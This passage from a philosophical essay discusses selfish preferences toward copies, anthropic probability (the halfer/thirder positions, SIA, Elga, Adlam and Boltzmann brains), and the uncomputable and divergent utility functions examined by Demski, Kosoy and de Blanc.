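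Other cases of copying provide some evidence that doesn't depend on coins or rooms. One example is a teleporter that scans you, builds an exact copy in another city and destroys the original. Armstrong thinks a psychologically selfish agent would gladly step into it, but a physically selfish one might refuse. If you already know whether you would step in, you have some reason to choose one column of the table over the other. But philosophers disagree about teleporters too, and many people have no firm view. Most people who would refuse also don't take the physical theory to its limit, which is to care about no later version of yourself. An agent who did would have no selfish reason to avoid jumping off a cliff, because she would regard the person who hit the ground as someone else.

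### Learning one's own name

The commenter who raised the question of C also presents a difficulty for agents who pay only £1/2. Suppose Jack values his own happiness and, when he doesn't know who he is, averages over the people he might be. He will pay up to £1/2 for the coupon. If he then learns that he is Jack, he stops counting the world where only Roger exists. That leaves a probability of a quarter for heads and a half for tails, so he will pay up to £2/3. He would also pay up to £2/3 if he learned that he was Roger. So before he learns his name, he refuses to pay 60p, even though he knows he would pay it after learning his name, whichever name it was.

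This is Button and colleagues' toggled experiment, with names in place of days. After heads there is only one person, who is randomly either Jack or Roger. The highest price Jack would pay violates the sure-thing principle in the same way as the double halfer's credence.

Armstrong replies that Jack's attitudes don't form a utility function over worlds. Before hearing his name, Jack counts a lone Roger's losses as fully as his own, but afterwards he doesn't count them at all. A consistent psychologically selfish agent would keep counting them, and would pay £1/2 before and after hearing his name.

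This makes the agent consistent but less recognisably selfish. He knows he is Jack, yet he turns down a bet that would be good for Jack because Roger would have lost money on it in a world where Jack never existed. Armstrong can answer that such an agent regards a lone Roger as himself under another name. To anyone who finds that hard to believe, the physically selfish agent looks like a better example of selfishness, and he will pay £2/3 whether or not he knows his name.

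### Learning which room

Wei Dai had raised a related objection in 2011, soon after Armstrong proposed that selfish agents behave like averaging ones. He asked what such an agent, after learning that she is in Room 1, should pay for a coupon that pays £1 on *heads*. The person created after heads is always in Room 1.

Armstrong answered that selfish agents have trouble committing themselves in advance. Before she learns her room, the agent thinks that after tails she would have only an even chance of being the person in Room 1. A commitment to buy the heads coupon for £x if she is in Room 1 is therefore worth

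½(1 − x) + ½ × ½(−x) = ½ − ¾x

and she should make it at any price below £2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is certain to be the one who pays after tails. The coupon is then worth ½(1 − x) + ½(−x), and her highest price drops to £1/2. Armstrong's explanation is that the news changed what she wants, as well as what she knows. Her interests after tails used to be spread over two rooms, and now they lie entirely in one.

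Such an agent can be exploited. For example, a dealer could get her to commit to buying the heads coupon for 60p if she is in Room 1. When she learns that she is, the coupon is worth only 50p to her, so she will sell it back for 52p. She loses 8p however the coin landed. If she is in Room 2, there is no trade. Armstrong acknowledged that an agent who breaks her commitments here may be exploitable in this way.

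Wei Dai's next example involves no copies. An experimenter takes a hundred people off the street and tosses a coin. He tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", almost anyone would say you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. But if you are selfish in the sense of averaging over the people who might be you, given what you have heard, you should pay no more than 50 cents, as if you had heard nothing. Suppose the ticket costs x dollars. In the heads world, 99 people heard "heads", and their average gain is 1 − x. In the tails world, one person did, and that person loses x. Each world has probability 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/2 − x.

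An agent like this learns from evidence only when the evidence rules out a whole possible world. In a large enough universe, somebody sees each possible piece of evidence, however misleading, so no evidence rules out any world, and she would almost never update.

Armstrong said that he had intended no such thing. If you average over all hundred people, including those who heard "tails", the ticket is worth

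½ × (1/100)[99(1 − x) − x]

and you should pay up to 99 cents. Wei Dai answered that averaging over everyone who exists would also commit the agent in Room 1 to paying up to £2/3 for the heads coupon, when Armstrong had just said £1/2. Averaging over a narrow group gives the first figure Armstrong wanted for Room 1 and the wrong answer on the street. Averaging over everybody gets the street right and changes the answer in Room 1.

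The later distinction between kinds of selfishness avoids part of this problem. The hundred people are not copies, and each has a body and a past that single them out in both worlds. A physically selfish person can reason that *she* would hear "heads" with a probability of 0.99 if the coin landed heads and 0.01 if it landed tails, and can pay 99 cents. But if the hundred people were copies, and each were selfish in the sense of caring, in any world, about the average gain of the copies who have had exactly her experiences, each would again pay only 50 cents.

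Adding up the gains of those copies would restore the higher price, because 99 people would gain after heads and one would lose after tails. This is in line with Wei Dai's suggestion to look for an account of selfishness in a rule closer to SIA, such as UDASSA. He said he still didn't know how to deal with copying or death.

### Designs for a selfish agent

Selfishness is hard to define for imaginary copies, so one may wonder how real people manage to be selfish. Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* approaches this question by describing three possible designs for a selfish agent.

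The first design has a utility function that depends on its own perceptions. It wants to receive pleasant inputs, and it is selfish because the only inputs it receives are its own. AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run, works like this. The second design has a fixed utility function over the whole world, but the function contains a detailed description of the agent and gives weight only to what happens to whoever fits that description. The third begins by caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

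The first and third designs are not reflectively consistent: agents built this way would want to change how they choose if they could. Wei Dai's test is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays. After tails, both agents refuse, the first because it expects only a loss from paying, and the third because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads.

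The second design avoids this, but it can't be how human selfishness begins, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One commenter suggests that we don't need a description if we can point. A computer file may contain a number that means "the data stored at this position". On your computer, that number picks out your data, and it still does if you move the whole computer. But if you copy the number to another computer, it picks out whatever is stored there instead. Human selfishness might work the same way. If so, it would be reliable as long as nobody copies people. If someone were copied, the copy's selfishness would point to the copy.

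Another commenter sees no mystery, since each of us is connected to only one nervous system and feels only its pleasures and pains. Wei Dai says that this is the first design. When the commenter doubts that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, Wei Dai gives a simpler objection. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for themselves and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, you regard both as your future self, so you want the chooser to give the 2 units away. If you are equally likely to be either person, you expect 1 unit if the chooser does this and only half a unit if they don't. But once the chooser exists, they are an egoist who feels only their own pleasure, so they take the 1 unit. Before the copying, you would therefore want to become a different kind of agent.

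An agent of the third kind could turn itself into one of the second kind by permanently freezing what it cares about now. Wei Dai points out that we humans might instead decide it was a mistake to let observations change our values, and rewind them to an earlier state. If we rewound them to before the first observation, we would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. He doesn't know whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them, or keep them as they are, including their inconsistencies.

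Armstrong similarly concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. An egoist who expects to be copied would do better, by her own present standards, if her copies cared about each other equally. If she arranged this, she could state their goals without the word "me", and they would only have to decide whether to add up their gains or average them. The people in the incubator can't assume that anyone has done this for them. They begin as two egoists with no shared past, and neither has had a reason to value the other's pound as much as her own.

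## When a utility function cannot be evaluated

One complaint about the button game was that a utility function is useless if you can't know its value for the world you live in. But people who say that a utility function "cannot be evaluated" may have any of five things in mind:

1. *The value is unknown for now.* A player in the button game doesn't know whether she has earned $10 or $2 until she leaves with the money.
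2. *Nobody will ever learn it.* The incubator creates two people in identical rooms, and the lights stay off. Its owner plants a tree in honour of the person in Room 1. Each of them would like the tree to be theirs, and neither will find out.
3. *It is undefined.* Jack wants the best for himself, but he has never considered whether a world that contains only his exact copy would be good for him.
4. *No program can calculate it.* A woman wants someone to make another copy of her one day, in a future that may have no end.
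5. *Its expected value does not converge.* An agent adds up the gains of all her copies, and she thinks there might be any number of them.

### Not knowing and not having decided

Ordinary ignorance does not prevent people from choosing. A man who buys life insurance will never learn how his children get on after his death, but he can estimate how much the money would help them. Similarly, if each person in the dark rooms thinks they are equally likely to be in either room, they should value the tree half as much as one they knew was theirs. *Against Self-Location* objects to the figure of a half, but that objection concerns their probabilities rather than what they want.

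Jack's difficulty is different because more information would not help him. He will pay up to £2/3 for the incubator's coupon if he is physically selfish, and up to £1/2 if he is psychologically selfish. He can't average the two prices as he would average over the rooms he might be in, because no fact about his wishes makes one of them correct. Similarly, if a man with two sons leaves his house to "my son" without having either one in mind, the lawyers can't discover which son he meant.

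An incomplete preference still settles many choices. Jack should buy at 40p and refuse at 80p whichever of the two ways he completes his preference. But at prices between 50p and 67p, there is no answer to whether a selfish person like Jack should buy until he decides what he cares about. This is a problem for a dissolution that ends with "it depends on your values", because Jack may not have the relevant values.

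### A button that may never be pushed

One commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* wondered whether the button game hides the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program. But the computer in the game only has to run the copies and pay them, not predict whether they will reach a decision, so the payoffs are easy to calculate.

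Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives a simple example of an uncomputable preference. You can push a button on any day, and the days never run out. If we simplify his figures, a history has utility 1 if you ever push the button and 0 if you never do. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. The utility function is computable if some program can read any such string, print a number as close to the true utility as we ask, and stop.

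Suppose a program could compute the utility to within 0.1. Given the history in which you never push the button, which is all zeros, it must print a number close to 0 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say none beyond the first million. Given a history in which you first push the button on day 1,000,001, it reads the same zeros and prints the same number, but the answer should be close to 1. So no such program exists, because although a single push proves that the utility is 1, no finite number of days without a push can prove that it is 0.

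The same argument shows that every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that for any history and any margin of error, there is a day after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. An agent who gives each day's pleasures half the weight of the previous day's has a continuous utility function, because everything after day 20 counts for less than a millionth of the total. The button preference is discontinuous because the utility can depend entirely on what happens after any given day.

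Some people take this as a reason to reject the preference. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers the histories in which you push the button only on day 1, only on day 2, and so on. These histories match the all-zero history for longer and longer, so they converge to it, but each has utility 1 while the all-zero history has utility 0. The post proposes ruling out utility functions that drop like this in the limit. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of rational agents, writes in a comment on Demski's essay that discontinuous utility functions seem strange and poorly motivated to her, and that an agent with one may have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with no best plan. If you get 1 − 1/t for first pushing the button on day t, you get 1/2 on day 2 and 0.9 on day 10. Waiting one more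 day is always better, but if you wait forever you get nothing.

The problem could also lie in how we wrote the histories down. A commenter suggests to Demski that if only the button matters, two worlds are enough, one where you push it and one where you don't. Demski replies that an agent sees one day at a time, so its descriptions of the world must include days. We could add a first digit that records whether you ever push the button, and a program could then read the utility from that digit. But the new notation also allows a 1 followed by endless zeros, which describes no possible world, and checking finitely many digits would never reveal the mistake.

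A program can sometimes approximate a utility function that it can't compute. For example, it can watch the button, report 0 until you push it, and report 1 from then on. Its reports never fall and always end up at the right number, although you can't tell whether a report of 0 is final. Wyeth and Hutter call such a function lower semicomputable. The same thing can happen when we evaluate plans instead of histories. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes two simple worlds that differ in one hidden bit, and an agent who wants to learn the bit. She could plan to run a little more of some program each day and reveal the bit only if that program halts. She can always work out what the plan tells her to do today, but a general method for evaluating such plans would solve the halting problem. For some goals, she could still calculate lower bounds that keep improving.

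### Values for propositions instead of worlds

Demski's own response is to stop assigning utilities to complete worlds. He uses a theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains, it treats acts, states of the world and consequences all as propositions, and gives each proposition both a probability and a value. It also assumes that you can always divide a proposition into more detailed ones, so no proposition describes a world completely. The values have to fit together. If you divide a proposition E according to whether A is true, then

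U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

In this theory, the woman with the button never needs to know whether an endless string contains a 1. Suppose she gives probability 1/4 to first pushing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The value of her situation is then her probability of ever pushing it. It starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one day without a push, 1/5 after two days and 1/9 after three. The rule above holds at each step. For example, the starting value is (1/4)(1) + (3/4)(1/3) = 1/2. She can do each calculation in finite time, and since pushing the button today is worth 1, she pushes it.

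Demski doesn't claim that this solves every problem with the button. If each day's delay brought a small benefit, an agent might put off pushing it forever while believing every day, without contradiction, that she would eventually push it.

Kosoy thinks the case for the theory is weak. In her counterexample, someone chooses a program at random on the first day by tossing a coin for each of its digits. On day n, a machine pushes the button if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. The proposition "the machine will push the button" therefore has an uncomputable value in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory too. Demski's method works when the probabilities happen to be simple,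 as in his example, but Kosoy asks how often that will be true of an uncomputable utility function. She also objects that he doesn't say what language the propositions are in or how observations should change their values.

In reply to Kosoy's earlier comments, Demski said he wants to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, so as not to rule out any that people really have. Kosoy would rather understand computable utility functions properly first. Her counterexample seems to refute the idea that moving from worlds to propositions removes uncomputability. It doesn't affect the more modest point that people can value a proposition without being able to value every world in which it is true.

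That point matters for copies, because "I am in Room 1" is a proposition and can have a value without anyone describing a whole world. But the rule for combining values also requires a probability for "I am in Room 1", and Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't supply one, so a halfer and a thirder could both use the theory without changing their minds. The commenter AlexMennen also points out that valuing an act by supposing one performs it seems to build in evidential decision theory, which would favour "not sim" in the button game. Demski grants this, but notes that James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, also uses the framework.

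*Learning the Value of Value Learning* uses the theory to model people who refine their values by dividing coarse propositions into finer ones as they understand more. Jack might start with a value for "I get a pound" and later divide it according to whether anyone has copied him. The rule requires the probability-weighted average of the finer values to equal the original one. But if he used to think copying had a one-in-a-billion chance, that case barely affects the average, so nearly any value for it would fit. His old preferences were consistent, but they don't determine what he should pay for the coupon.

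### Sums that never settle

Even if we can calculate the utility of every outcome, the expected utility may not exist, because it is a sum over all the hypotheses an agent considers, and an infinite sum may not converge to a number. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers agents who use something like UDASSA's universal distribution, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability. It proves that if such an agent's utility function is computable, her expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies within fixed limits.

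The reason is that a short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose the hypotheses are that you have 10 copies, 10¹⁰ copies, and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ copies. If each hypothesis takes ten more binary digits to write than the one before, it is about a thousand times less probable. But the second number is a billion times larger than the first, and the third has ten billion zeros, so the numbers still grow after you multiply them by their probabilities.

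De Blanc's proof generalizes this. List all the programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B(n) overtakes every computable function infinitely often, because a computable function that stayed above it would let us write a program that prints a number larger than B allows. For each program that sets a new record, take the hypothesis that the world will produce at least that much utility. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable rate, so the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the terms don't shrink towards zero and the sum can't converge.

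An agent who adds up her copies' gains has an unbounded utility function if she sets no limit on how many copies there could be. If she also uses a universal prior, the expected utility of even doing nothing may be undefined. An agent who averages the gains avoids this problem, provided there is a limit to what one copy can gain or lose.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents who value endless sequences of perceptions, and suggests several ways to avoid it. The agents could consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than their perceptions, in which case the proof no longer applies. They could also use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every plan has a finite expected utility. De Blanc thinks the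 simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

A bound also affects what the agent should pay in the incubator case. Suppose a gain of a pound to each of n copies is worth 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, so that it is worth 1/2 for one copy, 3/4 for two, and never more than 1. If losses count the same way, a gain to two copies is worth one and a half times a gain to one, and the agent should pay up to 60p for the coupon, which is between the averaging agent's price and the adding agent's. This price depends on a judgement about how much additional people matter, which a trustee outside the machine could make without choosing a measure.

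Infinitely many copies are harder to deal with, because the sum can fail even within a single world. Suppose that after tails the incubator creates an endless row of people, and that buying a coupon gains £1 for everyone in an odd-numbered room and loses £1 for everyone in an even-numbered one. If they all buy, the total gain is

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and never settles. If we take two odd rooms for every even one, the sum becomes

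(1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …

which grows without limit, although it still includes every room exactly once. Averaging doesn't help, since the average gain is 0 in the first order and 1/3 in the second. Here we might insist on following the room numbers, but copies scattered through an infinite universe have no first room.

In *A Stranger Priority?*, a thesis on anthropic reasoning and infinite ethics, Carlsmith (2022) observes that our theories sometimes break down at this point instead of just giving strange answers. An agent who adds up gains can avoid some of the trouble by counting only the people her choice affects. If two plans differ for a million people, she can add up a million differences and ignore everyone else. But the people in the row reason identically and choose alike, so any change of plan affects infinitely many of them.

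A bounded utility function is not enough here either. If we apply the formula 1 − (1/2)ⁿ separately to winners and losers, infinitely many winners contribute 1, infinitely many losers contribute −1, and the total is 0 whatever order we count them in. But the total would still be 0 if only one room in a thousand lost, or if a million of the losers became winners.

Anyone who wants such changes to count can give the rooms weights that add up to a finite number. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the coupon is worth

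1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 + … = 1/3

in any order. If we exchange the weights of the first two rooms, though, it is worth −1/6, and everyone should refuse it. So whether the coupon is a good buy depends on the weights, and the weights are a measure. UDASSA would supply one based on simplicity, and calling the weights degrees of caring would not make them easier to choose. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, one participant asks why we should care more about a distant moment just because its date has a short description. A dissolution that replaces credences with total utility therefore fails the test for a hidden choice when there are infinitely many copies.

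### A value nobody could approximate

The commenter who complained about the button game went further and claimed that a utility function has no use, in decision theory or anywhere else, if we can't approximate it at all even with unlimited computing power. If this is right, we could dismiss some selfish preferences as meaningless and ignore the puzzles they cause.

In a variant of Demski's button that tests the claim, a history has utility 1 if a machine pushes the button infinitely often and 0 if it eventually stops. Even after watching the machine for a million days, you can't be certain of the utility, because the machine could stop or restart tomorrow. No method of guessing from the pushes so far will settle on the right answer for every history, even if you can revise the guess as often as you like. If you had such a method, an opponent who knew it could leave the button alone until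 you guessed "it has stopped", as the method eventually must, then push it once and wait for you to guess that again. The opponent would push the button infinitely often, and you would be wrong infinitely often.

This utility function can still guide a choice. Suppose you must start one of two machines. One has a 90% chance of containing a mechanism that pushes the button every day forever, and the other has a 10% chance. The first is the better choice, and you can see this by valuing the proposition "it contains the mechanism" directly, without examining an endless history. In a comment on Demski's essay, John Wentworth makes the related point that a general can often tell that one action would improve his chance of winning a war more than another, even though he can't calculate that chance from everything he knows. People mostly choose by comparing options, which can be easy even when we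 can't calculate the value of either one.

The claim is false as it stands, and the best reply is that a decision requires only a ranking of the available acts. A narrower claim survives, which is that a difference in utility has no practical use if it could never change anyone's ranking of any acts. If two histories differ only in which of two identical copies is "really" me, and every choice comes out the same whatever utilities I give the two histories, I can drop the distinction.

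Jack's preference passes even this narrower test. After heads, no observation could show whether the one person who exists is Jack or Roger, yet caring about the difference raises Jack's highest price from £1/2 to £2/3. Anyone who calls the difference meaningless has to explain why caring about it adds 17p to his price. The most likely explanation is that ignoring the worlds where only Roger exists halves the weight of heads, just as SIA does. Jack's preference then has a use, but only because it functions as a measure.

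## Doing without a correct measure, and what science then loses

If measures keep reappearing under other names, we may have to use them, but that wouldn't make any of them correct. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher Emily Adlam argues that when several people in one world might be you, you may divide your confidence among them in any way that obeys the laws of probability. Accepting this would end the search for a correct measure, but it might also leave scientists unable to learn much about a very large universe.

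### Two ways of being lost

Suppose you wake without a clock and wonder whether it is six or seven. You woke only once this morning, so each answer belongs to a different possible world, one in which you slept seven hours and one in which you slept eight. Adlam calls this superficial self-location. Processes in your body determined when you woke, and a doctor who knew your habits could estimate the time as well as you can.

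In pure self-location, a single world contains several candidates for "me". Elga gives the example of Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defence Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same letter in a replica of the base and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Either man could know everything about both of them and still not know which one he is. No process assigned him to one body or the other. An onlooker could only ask whether Dr Evil is Dr Evil, and so can't share his uncertainty.

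Adlam's two copies, one with blue hair and one with green, are in the same position until they see a mirror. But if one of the dyes made the eyes sting, a copy with sore eyes would be uncertain only about which dye causes stinging, and a chemist could tell her.

Elga thinks the man with the letter should be exactly 1/2 confident that he is Dup, and should therefore surrender. On Adlam's view he may be 1/2 confident, but he may also be almost certain that he is Dr Evil and carry on with his plan.

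### Bets that only repeat one's goals

In his dungeon example, Bostrom supported a credence of 0.9 in blue partly by pointing out that if all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them will win. Adlam asks why a prisoner who wants money for himself should care how many of the others win. He can't favour himself, since he doesn't know which prisoner he is, but this doesn't oblige him to count everyone equally.

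She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Researchers make five copies of you and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. They keep the copies in a coma for a year and feed each one in proportion to her number. When each copy wakes, she bets on what her number is before she can tell how heavy she is. If the copies want the largest number of winners, they should all bet on 1, which two of them have. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and the two smallest weigh 40 kg each while the largest weighs 90 kg, they should all bet on 10.

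If you give copy *i*'s winnings a weight of cᵢ, you will bet as if your credence in being that copy were cᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. Once you have chosen the weights, there is nothing left to find out. In an ordinary bet on a coin, by contrast, someone who has decided to win as much money as possible still has to find out whether the coin is fair.

This extends the earlier point that choices reveal only the product of probability and caring. It shows that bets can't identify the right credence, but a believer in indifference can reply that the right credence never depended on bets.

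### Bertrand's paradox

Under the principle of indifference, we give equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. Bertrand's paradox is that the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Adlam's example is a needle dropped on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If we treat all the needle's possible angles as equally likely, it crosses a crack with probability 2/π, about 64%. If we instead treat every distance it might reach across the boards as equally likely, the probability is 50%.

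We can test by experiment whether a needle is equally likely to land at every angle. It is if someone drops it without looking, but not if they aim at the cracks. Adlam argues that indifference works for needles when the way we divide the possibilities happens to match the process that produces the result. No process makes the letter's reader Dr Evil or Dup, so there is nothing to match, whether we divide the probability equally per person or per kilogram.

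The philosopher David Builes replies that his version of the principle fixes the division in advance by giving each centred world an equal share. Adlam compares this to a rule that always assigns equal probabilities to the six faces of a die, which would be wrong for loaded dice. Builes also points out that if Dr Evil is more than 1/2 confident of being Dr Evil, so is Dup, and two people with the same evidence then disagree. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if some division is uniquely rational, which is the point in dispute.

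Equal shares per person still seem less arbitrary than equal shares per kilogram, since people are the ones who wonder who they are. Adlam worries that a rule like this gives consciousness a special role that physics doesn't. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces a known risk, but Dr Evil may have no idea how likely he is to be Dup, which is different from knowing that the probability is 1/2.

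### Elga's coin

Elga derives the claim that similar people deserve equal credence, using a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss the coin and make a duplicate of him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake in the same state of mind. Each should be 10% confident of heads, and should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss made no difference to the copying.

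Now suppose he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he should still be 10% confident of heads. If *a* is his credence that he is Al, this requires

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

To support the last step, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows only this, and has learned nothing about how the coin landed. Adlam agrees that he should be 10% confident of heads. Each possible world now contains one waking person, so his uncertainty is superficial. But she denies that we can infer anything from this about the case in which both men wake.

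Another of Elga's cases creates a problem for her denial. Both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin landed heads, or Al if it landed tails. Suppose a man starts out 90% confident that he is Al and is still awake after the five minutes. The coin had a 10% chance of landing heads, so heads-and-Al and tails-and-duplicate each had a probability of 0.09. Ordinary updating would therefore make him 50% confident of heads. If the right answer is 10%, he has to update in some other way.

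Adlam is willing to accept this loss. She thinks we should probably update by something like the double halfers' two-step rule, which deals with possible worlds first and then with the people in them. She says in a footnote that double halfers seem to be right about Sleeping Beauty.

### Emeralds, balls and wolves

In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that these puzzles were never specifically about observers. He starts with an example from John Leslie in which three people each receive an emerald and, centuries later, 5,000 other people each receive one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should apparently be 5,000/5,003 confident that you belong to the later group. The same reasoning gives the same figure if you have a green ball that came from either a group of three or a group of 5,000, even though that case involves no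 uncertainty about who you are.

Burock argues that in both cases we don't know how the selection happened, and that the answer depends on this. Suppose a forest contains one wolf pack, which is equally likely to have five wolves or ten. If a ranger was going to show you a wolf whatever the pack's size, you learn nothing about that size from seeing one. If the forest instead contains a pack of five and a pack of ten, a wolf you happen to spot probably belongs to the larger pack. Statisticians have methods for correcting this kind of bias. Burock concludes that anyone who treats observers differently from wolves must explain what makes observers special.

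Burock is right that the arithmetic is the same, but some process selected the ball and the wolf. You could ask the ranger how he chose the wolf, whereas nobody can tell Dr Evil how he came to be the one he is. In Adlam's terms, the balls and wolves involve only superficial self-location, or none at all. Burock's argument explains why the intuition about emeralds feels natural, but it doesn't supply the missing fact about selection.

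### When someone sees everything

Whether Dr Evil's confidence has a correct value may matter even though nobody has ever duplicated a person, because the universe may already contain duplicates of us. Bostrom notes that an evaporating black hole emits particles at random, so it has a tiny chance of emitting anything, including a brain that seems to remember reading an instrument. If there are infinitely many black holes, every observation a human could make almost certainly occurs somewhere.

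Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, roughly the value we measure, and another puts it at 3.1. Both imply that someone, somewhere, measures 2.7. If our evidence is only that someone has made this measurement, it supports both theories equally, and measuring the temperature can't help us choose between them. Adding that the instruments work doesn't help, because the second theory also implies that someone with working instruments measures 2.7, in a place where the local temperature happens to be unusually low. Bostrom considers this conclusion absurd and infers that our evidence must be that *we* measured 2.7.

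In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) quantify the problem with a simple model. A universe goes through 1,000 cycles, each either red or blue throughout. Each cycle has a 1/10 probability of containing an observer. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other a particular 100 are red and the rest are blue. You consider the theories equally likely, and then you see that your cycle is red.

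| Evidence | Probability if all are red | Probability if 100 are red | Credence in "all red" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees red | almost 1 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.99997 | 50% |
| A randomly chosen observer sees red | almost 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

If observers were much rarer, the first row would look like the second. If the probability of an observer were 1/100,000 per cycle, the chance that anyone sees red would be about 1% on the first theory and 0.1% on the second, so the evidence would favour "all red" by ten to one without any assumption about who you are. The difficulty arises only when a theory implies so many observers that someone is almost sure to see whatever you see. Neal's method has the same difficulty, and the random draw that Brewer and colleagues add is one way to remove it.

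As in Bostrom's three-rooms case, the draw can't favour either theory if the reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence. But *Observation Selection Theory Applied* points out that the draw can favour one if the class also includes observers whose experiences differ very slightly from yours. Most of them will have measured about 2.7 if that is the true temperature, but not if it is 3.1.

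Hartle and Srednicki entirely reject the assumption that we are a random draw. Suppose a theory implies that intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and outnumber us 99 to 1. If we were a random draw from the solar system's inhabitants, we would have only a 1% chance of being human on this theory, so we should be nearly certain, without looking, that Jupiter is empty. They call this reasoning the selection fallacy. They add that if noticing that one is human were like drawing a lot, the two of them would be two independent pieces of evidence against Jovians. They conclude that our data cannot distinguish between theories on which those data certainly occur somewhere, however many times the data occur.

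Their example is a good argument against one kind of draw, but it doesn't show that we can do without any. In a reply, *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), the physicists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin note that SIA first multiplies the odds of the Jovian theory by 100, because that theory implies 100 times as many observers, and this exactly cancels the penalty. In the model with red and blue cycles, SIA still favours "all red" by ten to one, since that theory implies ten times as many observers who see red. SIA gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but anyone who adopts it for this reason must also accept its conclusion in the presumptuous philosopher case.

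### Boltzmann brains

Bostrom could ignore brains from black holes because he expected ordinary observers to outnumber them enormously. But on some cosmological models, the universe keeps expanding forever after the stars have died, and particles occasionally come together by chance to form a brain with false memories, called a Boltzmann brain. Given unlimited time, infinitely many would form with exactly your memories. If you then reason as if you were randomly drawn from everyone with your evidence, you should conclude that you are one of these brains.

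Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, argue that we should test our assumptions about who we are together with our physics. A physical theory makes third-person predictions about what happens at each place. To predict what *we* will see, we must add a set of weights, called a xerographic distribution, for the copies we might be. Srednicki and Hartle call the theory and the distribution together a framework, and observation tests the framework as a whole.

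*The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) applies this to a theory that implies one ordinary observer and a large number of Boltzmann brains, all with our present data. Suppose there are a million brains. The ordinary observer's future will resemble the past, while the brains' futures will be chaotic. If every observer gets equal weight, your chance of a normal next few seconds is about one in a million. If the ordinary observer gets all the weight, you expect a normal future. If you began with equal confidence in the two frameworks and the next few seconds turn out to be normal, you should then favour the second by about a million to one.

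However, the test relies on your memory of having waited. A brain that formed a moment ago might have the same memory, and *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), by the physicist Sean Carroll, grants that we don't quite have data showing that we aren't such brains. Srednicki and Hartle have a better reason for discounting this possibility. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics lessons are accidents, so you have no evidence for the physics that led you to believe in Boltzmann brains. Srednicki and Hartle call trusting our records a working assumption on which all of science depends.

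Elga's principle rules out this decision. It requires equal credence in being an ordinary observer and in being a brain with the same experiences in the same world, so a follower of Elga who wants to trust her records has to doubt any theory on which the brains are in the majority. Adlam allows her to keep the theory and give the brains no weight. This seems practically sensible to Adlam, because a brain that lasts an instant can't benefit from anything it wins.

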